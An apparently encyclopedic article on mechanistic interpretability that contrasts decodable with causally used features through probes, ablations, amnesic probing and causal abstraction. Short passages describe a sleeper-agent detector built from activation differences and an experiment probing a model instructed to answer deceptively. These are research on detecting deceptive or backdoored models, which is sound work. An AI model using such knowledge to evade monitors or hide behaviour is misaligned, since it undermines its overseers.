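# Causal-role and computational definitions of features in neural networks

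## Readable information and used information

A feature is a unit of what an artificial neural network represents or computes, such as the presence of a curve in an image or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, disagree about what the word should mean. Some define features by what an observer can read out of the network's internal numbers. Others use causal-role definitions, which define features by how the rest of the network uses those numbers in later computation.

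### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into an output by passing it through layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations, the numbers an internal layer computes, vary with the input. Each entry in a layer's list of activations is a neuron, or unit.

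A layer's activations can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. Directions became popular because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. However, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) that the coefficients that define a direction are usually not part of the network. Researchers have to choose or learn them from infinitely many possibilities.

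Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this total as a shared channel that parts of the model read from and write to. Information that an early layer writes there may therefore reach many later parts, or it may remain there without affecting anything.

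Researchers test what information activations hold by training a probe, a small model that predicts a property from them. For example, they might collect the activations for a few thousand sentences, label each sentence's subject as singular or plural, train the probe on some of the sentences and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines activations as bearing information about a property if and only if someone can find a probe whose average error on unseen inputs falls below a set threshold. The definition applies to the whole pattern of activations across many inputs, since the activations for a single input are informative only relative to some way of decoding them.

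An intervention changes the activations instead of reading them. The experimenter runs the network, overwrites a chosen part z partway through, and lets the remaining layers compute from the altered numbers. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the value that z takes on another input. With m for some measurement of the output, the indirect effect of z on input x is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

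where $z_1$ is the value z has anyway and $z_2$ the value the experimenter puts there.

### Why the choice of definition matters

Probes support a definition by decodability, and interventions support a definition by causal role. Many working definitions require both. Barez and colleagues, for example, require a feature to be predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. But a candidate feature can meet one condition without the other, and how much that matters depends on what one wants the feature for.

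Explanations need the causal condition. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher blames the error on BERT mistaking "waltzes" for a verb. A probe that decodes "verb" from the activations gives this explanation some support, but the explanation is false if BERT would have made the same judgement without that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar problem in neuroscience, where researchers could decode the category of an object a person saw from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it.

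The need for the causal condition is even clearer when editing a model's behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each direction two scores. The input score measures how well the words associated with the direction match the text that activates it, and the output score measures how well those words match its effect on the text the model generates. Steering, which pushes activations along a direction to change what the model writes, worked much better with directions that had a high output score. Directions with a high input score did comparatively little, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

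Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe more directly. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements True or False, and split its activations at layer 20 into 16,384 dictionary directions. They ranked the directions once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's preference for True over False responded to small changes in them. The top hundred of each ranking shared only 12 directions. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the rankings are related, but weakly. The researchers then ablated some of the directions, which means removing their contribution. Ablating 16 directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 percent. Ablating 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped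 6 percent, and ablating random directions flipped 1 percent.

Part of that gap arises because the researchers selected the shared directions partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 percent when they ranked directions on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. A direction's weight in the probe is still a poor guide to its weight in the model's decision, but it gives some information, since the probe-only directions had more effect than random ones.

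Monitoring is the exception, because an alarm only has to correlate with the danger, whether or not the model uses the information the alarm reads. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The detector scores inputs along the average difference in activation between contrasting prompts, such as yes and no answers to whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 percent (the chance that a triggered input scores higher than an untriggered one). The survey nonetheless lists judging a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses of probing.

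### The equality network

In a large model, nobody knows in advance which information the later layers use, so it helps to have a network small enough to check by hand. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) provide one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It performs a task from psychology in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

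Let each of the four inputs $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ be 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible inputs. Writing activations as rows, the network computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1)$, then $k = \mathrm{ReLU}(hW_2)$, then $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(kW_3)$. The first two weight matrices have one row for each number a layer receives and one column for each unit it computes:

| W₁ | to h₁ | to h₂ | to h₃ | to h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
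| from x₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| from x₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| from x₄ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

| W₂ | to k₁ | to k₂ | to k₃ | to k₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from h₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| from h₂ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| from h₃ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| from h₄ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last matrix, $W_3$, is a single column: $k_1$ and $k_2$ each have weight 1, and $k_3$ and $k_4$ each have weight −0.99.

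Multiplying out the first step gives four hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

The first two rows of $W_2$ are identical, and so are the last two. The next layer therefore receives nothing from these units except the sums $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. Since at most one unit in each pair is above zero, $p$ is 0 when $x_1 = x_2$ and 1 when they differ, and $q$ does the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The second hidden layer is then

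$$k_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q), \quad k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p), \quad k_3 = p, \quad k_4 = q,$$

and the output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(|p - q| - 0.99p - 0.99q)$. A value of zero means "same relation" and anything above zero means "different relation".

| p | q | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | Before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
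| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same |

If the −0.99 entries in $W_3$ were positive, two unequal pairs would give 1.98 and the wrong answer. This network is derived from a larger one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which has the same form and subtracts slightly less than $p + q$ from $|p - q|$. The subtraction is needed for inputs other than 0 and 1. For the input (3, 0, 1, 0), for example, both pairs are unequal but $|p - q|$ is 2. With only 0s and 1s, $|p - q|$ alone would distinguish the cases.

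A probe can determine with perfect accuracy which of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is larger by computing $h_1 - h_2$, which is 1 when $x_1$ is larger, −1 when $x_2$ is larger and 0 when they are equal. No later unit depends on this difference. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first two hidden units are (1, 0). Replacing them with (0, 1) reverses the sign of the probe's output but leaves $p$, and everything computed from it, unchanged. This is because the direction (1, −1, 0, 0) multiplied by $W_2$ gives zero, so adding any multiple of it to the hidden units has no effect on the next layer.

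By contrast, the network does use whether $x_1$ equals $x_2$. On (0, 0, 0, 0) the answer is "same", and setting $h_1$ to 1 changes it to "different". Flipping $p$ in this way reverses the answer on all 16 inputs.

A careless experimenter would mistake readable information for used information. Setting both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero on (1, 0, 0, 0) changes the answer because it makes an unequal pair look equal. The same ablation also erases the order of the inputs, so the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network uses order.

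### Four cases of use

Harding's definition of use guards against this mistake by requiring that the output get worse when the information about a property, as the later system decodes it, is reduced and the activation is otherwise unchanged. For the equality network, a simpler test is whether the answer changes at all. Let $h(x)$ be the activation at some location and $D(h(x))$ the answer that the later layers compute from it. A change to $h(x)$ is clean if it alters a property Z, leaves alone whatever else the later layers read, and only puts in values that the units take on some input. The later layers use Z on input x if some clean change alters $D(h(x))$.

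This condition determines whether a property is used on a single input. Over a range of inputs, a property is used on some inputs if the condition holds for at least one of them but not all. Equality of $x_1$ and $x_2$, changed at the first hidden layer, meets the condition on every input. Its copy in $k_3$ does not, because changing $k_3$ alone flips the answer only when $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, which is 4 of the 16 inputs. The count depends on whether the output is taken to be the answer or the number $y$. Changing $k_3$ changes $y$ on 8 of the 16 inputs, because on four more inputs $y$ rises from 0.01 to 1 without affecting the answer.

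A property is usable but never used if it is decodable in a form that later layers could read, yet no clean change to it alters the answer on any input. In this network, the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is such a property. An extra column in $W_2$ containing 1, −1, 0, 0 would pass on whether $x_1$ is larger, but the network has no such column. Probing alone cannot detect that this column is missing, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats probe results as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. Geiger and colleagues call linear decodability a decent heuristic for what a downstream system can easily read out, and the order of the inputs is perfectly linearly decodable.

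In the remaining case, several later units use the same information, so a change to Z affects the answer through more than one of them. Here $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ all receive $p$. One can test each unit separately by flipping $p$ for that unit while the others still receive the original value.

| Original p, q | Flip p for k₁ only | For k₂ only | For k₃ only | For all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
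| 0, 0 | answer changes | no change | no change | answer changes |
| 1, 0 | answer changes | no change | no change | answer changes |
| 0, 1 | no change | answer changes | answer changes | answer changes |
| 1, 1 | no change | no change | no change | answer changes |

When $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, either $k_2$ or $k_3$ is enough to carry the change, so the change still gets through when one of them is shielded from it, which proves nothing about the shielded unit. When both pairs are unequal, $k_2$ and $k_3$ have to change together to carry it. Someone who tested the units one at a time on the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would wrongly conclude that none of them uses the equality of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

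Even when a test correctly shows that a network uses the information in a unit, we learn little about what the unit does with it. For example, $k_2$ compares the two pairs and $k_3$ passes $p$ along for subtraction, but the single-unit test gives the same result for both when $p = 0$ and $q = 1$. Hu and colleagues treat this as a separate principle, distinguishing a component's causal relevance from its causal role.

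All these verdicts relied on $W_2$ and $W_3$ to show what the later layers read, and therefore which changes were clean. In a trained language model, researchers are still trying to find this out, so a causal-role definition may be circular. It defines features by how later parts of the network use them, but researchers describe those later parts by the features they read and compute.

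## Testing use by removing decoded information, from 2018

By 2018 researchers commonly probed language models for linguistic properties such as tense, and many took high probe accuracy as evidence that the model relied on the property. Others suspected that the probe was learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training a probe to predict it. The model could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them has memorised them. They defined a probe's selectivity as the gap between its accuracy on the real property and its accuracy on the arbitrary labels. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that decoded parts of speech about equally well.

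High selectivity makes it more likely that the activations hold the information, but it is not evidence that the model uses that information. To test this, researchers had to interfere with the activations. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to alter the activations of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) lists guiding such interventions as one possible goal of a probe.

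### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether models encode properties that are not useful for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers started with a dataset of about 390,000 sentence pairs and kept the nearly 70,000 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a model do the task. They trained some models on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of the full dataset, then probed all of them for tense.

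The probes did about as well whether or not tense had varied in training. For a model that adds up word vectors, accuracy was 82.4 percent when tense had varied and 82.2 percent when it had not, where guessing gives 50 percent. In the three LSTM models, the gap was at most two percentage points. The results were similar for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on the adding model fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent. That was still above chance, and whether tense had varied in training still made no difference.

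A synthetic task ruled out the possibility that the information was inherited. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the first string "entailed" the second if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. A probe detected whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance, although c was irrelevant to the answer. Networks with fewer units solved the task equally well but gave lower probe accuracy, so spare capacity probably partly explains why the networks encoded the c.

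These experiments show that a model can encode a property without benefiting from it, but the property could still affect the model's behavior. For example, a model trained only on past-tense sentences might respond differently to a present-tense one. Testing this requires changing the activations.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the activations and seeing whether the model gets worse at its task. They tested this on BERT's ability to predict words. Their procedure has four steps:

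1. Fit a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per class.
2. Project every activation h, written as a column, onto the null space of W, the set of vectors to which the probe gives a score of zero.
3. Fit a new probe to the projected activations, since other directions may carry the same information, and project again. Stop when a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common class.
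4. Let the rest of the model compute from what is left, and measure how its predictions change.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). With $W^{+}$ for the pseudoinverse of W, the projection is

$$P_{N(W)} = I - W^{+}W, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W\,P_{N(W)}\,h = 0.$$

For a probe with a single direction w of length 1, this amounts to replacing h with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.

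Removing directions damages a model's performance whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the property after the removal and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

BERT's accuracy was about 94 percent before any information was removed, because its input in this experiment included the word it had to predict. Its activations have 768 dimensions.

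| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
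| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable information that the model did not need. Probes identified them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, compared with about 59 percent for guessing, yet BERT performed very slightly better after they were removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them at the layer tested.

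Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the number of deleted directions varied widely. Removing dependency labels left only 30 of 768 dimensions, so the model's breakdown was to be expected. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence than the correlation.

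The method revealed more about how BERT uses parts of speech. When the researchers masked the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. In one set of examples, the predictions "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final". BERT apparently relies on this information to tell when the masked word should be a grammatical one.

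### What removal can get wrong

Removing one property can also remove a correlated one. In the equality network, for example, the later layers use whether $x_1$ equals $x_2$ but never which of them is larger. Suppose a probe predicts, yes or no, whether $x_1$ is larger. The hidden unit $h_1$ is 1 exactly when the answer is yes, so the least-squares probe puts all its weight on $h_1$, and projecting that direction out sets $h_1$ to zero. The later layers then treat pairs with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ as equal, which flips the network's answer on 4 of the 16 inputs. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the network uses order.

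The mistake disappears if the labels are 1 for larger, −1 for smaller and 0 for equal. The probe then reads $h_1 - h_2$, and the projection turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (½, ½). This removes the order but keeps the sum $p = h_1 + h_2$, and no answer changes. Returning the labels would not have exposed the error in the yes-or-no version, because a retrained layer could add the returned label to $h_2$ and recover $p$.

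This is hard to avoid in practice. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue formally that a probe trained on a property with two values will usually also rely on features that happen to correlate with that property. The projection deletes whatever the probe relies on, including those correlated features.

Removal can also be incomplete. INLP only guarantees that linear probes fail, and most later layers are nonlinear. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and probed the layers after it. With the words visible, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points, because the later layers had recovered much of the information that a linear probe could no longer find.

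Many studies delete only the one direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example network that stores a binary value y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, y). The model then fails if its later layers use the first copy and is unharmed if they use the second. In both cases y is still perfectly decodable, so neither result shows whether the model depends on y.

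Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained to track either whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones or the result of a series of permutations. Deleting one direction reduced their above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9 percent, which on its own would suggest that they did not use the decoded value. Jiang then deleted directions until probes failed or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. This reduced above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4 percent.

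One training run gave the opposite result. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe for odd or even was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance, but the network still solved the task. The odd-or-even information may have survived in a nonlinear form. Jiang does not resolve how to remove such traces, and notes that an earlier attempt to block one kind of nonlinear probe did not block another.

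Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error. They call an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties unchanged, and they checked both with separately trained probes. They tested interventions on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. Every method showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. In every layer, methods that switched the property to another value, such as from singular to plural, did better than methods that erased it.

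That is a good reason to prefer switching. Switching also gives a sharper prediction, because the model should produce a particular verb form when the subject is switched, whereas erasure only predicts that the model will do worse. Canby and colleagues also object that earlier critics asked whether a model could be fine-tuned to use the supposedly removed property, rather than whether it already uses it. Their own checks still partly have the original problem, because they judge an intervention by what probes can decode afterwards.

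### The 2025 repetition

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six BERT experiments with less disruptive ways of removing information. Mean projection takes the average activation for each class, subtracts the average for all other classes, and projects out the resulting direction. It removes one direction per class, which meant between 12 and 45 directions in these experiments instead of several hundred. LEACE also works from the labels in a single step, and it provably removes all linearly decodable information about the property.

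The table gives word accuracy in percent after each removal, with the result for equally many random directions in brackets.

| Method | Grammatical dependency | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
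| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, the result for fine part of speech did not replicate. The replication needed 765 directions, compared with 585 in the original, and this time random removal did more damage than targeted removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attributed this to chance differences in how the probes were trained. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage than random removal for all three properties, and random removal had little effect.

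The new results are better evidence for the original conclusion that BERT uses syntactic information, but the effect is much smaller. Removing dependency labels originally lowered accuracy by 87 points and now lowers it by 15 or 7, depending on the method, so most of the original drop probably came from deleting nearly all other information as well. Fine part of speech replaced dependency as the most important of the three properties. Coarse part of speech was the easiest to decode, and removing it lowered accuracy the least. This fits the claim that probe accuracy does not track importance, although coarse part of speech also had the fewest directions to delete.

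Giving the model the correct labels again and retraining it brought accuracy to nearly 97 percent after mean projection or LEACE, and to between 87 and 97 percent after INLP. Accuracy can exceed BERT's original 94 percent because, as Elazar and colleagues had found, labels and retraining add three to four points even when no information has been removed. A full recovery would therefore be 97 or 98 percent.

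The repetition reports single runs, and it could not include phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable, so nobody has checked the most striking original finding in this way. The new methods are also still linear. In the equality network, equal and unequal pairs have the same average input, so mean projection would remove nothing from the input layer, even though the network goes on to compute equality.

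### Which features carry a probe's effect

Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe into dictionary directions. Projecting the probe's whole direction out of the model flipped 18.1 percent of the answers. The table compares this with ablating 16 dictionary directions at a time, averaged over five runs.

| What they removed | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 directions ranked high on both alignment and influence | 12.1 |
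| 16 directions most aligned with the probe | 6.8 |
| 16 random directions | 0.7 |

The researchers found the most effective set of 16 directions by training a mask to pick out those that contributed most to the probe's score, which depends on how active each direction is as well as where it points. Ablating these 16 flipped 17.6 percent of the answers, and only three of those directions were among the 16 most aligned. A probe can therefore lead researchers to features the model uses, as long as they take activity into account. Ablating directions chosen only by the model's sensitivity to small changes flipped just 5.4 percent.

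The shared set may recover less than the two thirds of the probe direction's effect that Tiwari and colleagues report. Subtracting a dictionary direction removes all of its contribution, including the part at right angles to the probe, and equal counts of flips need not involve the same statements. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from True to False, and the model's factual accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. A tendency to answer "True" would also produce this pattern, which the researchers take to mean that the directions carry the truth signal.

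The dictionary may also leave out something the model uses. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, which favors capturing whatever varies most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that variation can be a bad measure of importance. They trained a network to output two independent properties of a list of bits. The easy one was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly and sent each directly to its own output, so the two had equal computational roles.

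Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy property accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the activations of the layer just before the output, and the hard one for around 5 percent. Part of this gap arose because the network learned the easy property first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers taught the hard one first. A summary that kept only the two dimensions of greatest variation preserved the easy property perfectly, but the hard one could be decoded from it only at chance.

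The researchers shifted the activations along the direction for one property at a time and confirmed that both representations affected the network's answers. They could flip every answer about that property without changing any answer about the other, and the hard property needed a smaller shift. The two representations therefore have equal status under a causal-role definition, although one would rank far above the other by variance.

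### Whether unused representations count

Information that a network holds but does not use is a problem for any definition of features. One option is to exclude it as a by-product. The string-matching network's record of the letter c does not explain its answers, and a list of features that included every such record would be very long. Ivanova and colleagues describe an extreme case, which neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, although the retina does not recognise objects. If everything decodable counted as a feature, a network's raw input would already contain every feature that the network goes on to compute. Requiring the probe to be linear avoids this conclusion, but the requirement is somewhat arbitrary because the network's later layers are mostly nonlinear.

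Lampinen and colleagues adopt the view, common in neuroscience, that a representation must be decodable and must also affect behaviour in the expected way. Some methods developed since 2024 discard directions that do not affect later layers.

The case for keeping unused information is that the network might use it on another input. Removing phrase-boundary information from BERT made no difference when the word being predicted was visible, but when that word was masked, the removal lowered performance by about one point, compared with less than half a point for removing random directions. An intervention can also activate pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs.

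Further training might also use the decoded information. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their finished networks, with labels that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. The properties a network represents strongly can thus shape what later systems learn from it. Ravichander and colleagues likewise defend probes as a way to learn what a representation offers to whoever reuses it. Safety monitors reuse a network's representations in this way.

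Causal-role definitions can accommodate the argument from other inputs, as long as anyone who calls a feature unused says which inputs they tested. Further training and added readers are different because they change the network. When explaining what a model does now, it seems right to leave out information that only a modified model would use. But leaving it out would be a mistake when predicting what fine-tuning could bring out or what an outsider could extract.

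Exclusion has an odd consequence. If someone gave the equality network a unit that reads the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and connected it to a new output, that order would become a feature of the first hidden layer, although the layer itself had not changed. Supporters of causal-role definitions must accept this, and can do so consistently, because they hold that whether something is a feature always depends partly on what reads it.

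## Features as variables in a causal model, from 2020

Removing a property from a network's activations can show that the network relies on it, but not what the network does with it. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced a more demanding test in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They wrote a small algorithm that solves the network's task, chose one of the algorithm's variables, and looked for a part of the network that plays the same role. To test a candidate part, they copied its activations from one input into a run on another and checked whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicts. This work led to a definition of a feature as a variable in a high-level causal model that the network implements.

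This partly answers the charge of circularity. The algorithm specifies all its variables and the functions between them together, and only its inputs and outputs need an agreed meaning in advance, so researchers don't have to describe the later layers by the features they read. The drawback is that someone has to come up with the algorithm.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model, as *Causal Abstraction* defines it, consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. The obvious model for the equality task has four inputs, two intermediate variables and an output:

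$$E_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad E_2 = [X_3 = X_4], \qquad R = [E_1 = E_2].$$

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so R = 1 means "same relation". The equality network is also a causal model, with one variable per unit and the weights and ReLUs as mechanisms. We call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, if $E_1$ is fixed at 1, it no longer depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$, but R still depends on $E_1$ and $E_2$. For a model M and an intervention i, let $\mathrm{Run}(M_i)$ be the values of all the variables after the intervention.

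An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its constants from another run. The experimenter chooses a base input b, a source input s and a part Z of the model, records the value Z(s) that Z takes on the source, and then runs

$$L_{b,\; Z \leftarrow Z(s)},$$

which is the network on the base input with Z held at its source value. Several parts can take their values from several sources at once. The same operation works on H, where Z is one of the algorithm's variables.

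### When a network implements a model

To compare the two models, one needs a map τ that translates states of the network into states of H, and a map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on H. Together they must cover every state of H and every intervention under consideration. H is then an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

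If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state into a state of the causal model H, we must get the same state as if we had translated the intervention and run H under it.

Constructive abstraction adds a restriction on the maps. Each variable X of the high-level model gets its own group of units, no unit belongs to two groups, and a separate map $\pi_X$ turns that group's values into a value of X. The comparison ignores the remaining units. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, illustrate this with an older example in which 99 people vote on a petition. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. It also replaces the total with a variable for whether the total exceeds 49. Fixing one group's count at 20 corresponds to making any 20 of its members vote yes, since nothing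 later depends on which 20 they are.

In the equality network, $E_1$ corresponds to the units $h_1$ and $h_2$, $E_2$ to $h_3$ and $h_4$, and R to whether y is zero. No variable corresponds to the second hidden layer. The translation of the inputs determines the maps for the hidden units. To find these maps, one runs each input through both models and labels the hidden state with the value that the high-level variable takes on that input. The state (0, 0) of $h_1$ and $h_2$ gets the label "equal", and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) get "unequal". If the same hidden state needed two different labels, the proposed alignment would already have failed.

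Up to this point the procedure resembles probing, since it relates hidden states only to the inputs that produced them. The interventions test how those states affect the model's output.

### Two swaps on the equality network

In one example, the base input is (1, 0, 1, 1). Its first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), its output is 0.01, and its answer is "different". The source input is (1, 1, 0, 1), in which the first pair is equal and the second is not. Its hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), and its answer is also "different".

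Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source into the base run gives (0, 0, 0, 0), an output of 0 and the answer "same". The algorithm also gives "same", because both pairs now count as equal. Neither input gives this answer on its own, so the swap cannot have just copied the source's answer.

With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 such swaps for each of $E_1$ and $E_2$, and 4,096 that replace both from separate sources. The network's output matches the algorithm's prediction in every case, because the later layers receive only p and q. *Causal Abstraction* works through a larger version with three possible shapes for each object. This version has 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps for each variable and 531,441 for both together, and a computer check confirmed that the network's output always matches the algorithm's.

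With the same base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source, the swap turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which has no effect on the later layers, as the earlier comparison with a probe showed. A yes-or-no variable for whether $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ would be "no" for both (0, 0) and (0, 1). But copying (0, 0) into this base changes the answer to "same", while copying (0, 1) leaves it at "different". No mechanism could produce both results from the same "no", so the network does not implement any model with this variable at this location.

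However, a variable with three values ("first larger", "second larger" and "equal") would also pass every swap, because the high-level model could treat the first two values alike. Constructive abstraction alone therefore does not rule out a variable that includes a distinction the network never uses, as long as the variable also includes one the network does use. Even the entire network, including the details it never uses, is a constructive abstraction of itself.

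Excluding order also requires that two values of a variable count as different only if replacing one with the other can change something later. *Causal Abstraction* calls joining values a value merge, and connects it with a well-known example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird pecks at any shade of red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. In the same way, "the first is larger" is too specific a cause of the network's answer. Merging the two unequal values leaves a variable that distinguishes only equal from unequal.

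### Experiments on natural language inference

For their 2020 experiment, Geiger and colleagues built a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in one word, with one of the two words more general than the other. Holding flowers entails holding plants, but if both sentences contain "not", the entailment is reversed. Their algorithm's one intermediate variable records which of the two words is more general. The algorithm reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not" and otherwise returns it unchanged.

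After training on general inference data, BERT was right on 94.4 percent of the pairs without negation and 2.2 percent of those with it, so its answers evidently didn't take "not" into account. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it was right on 90 percent of other negated pairs, whose substituted words had not appeared in that training. This behaviour fits the algorithm, but a network could produce it in other ways.

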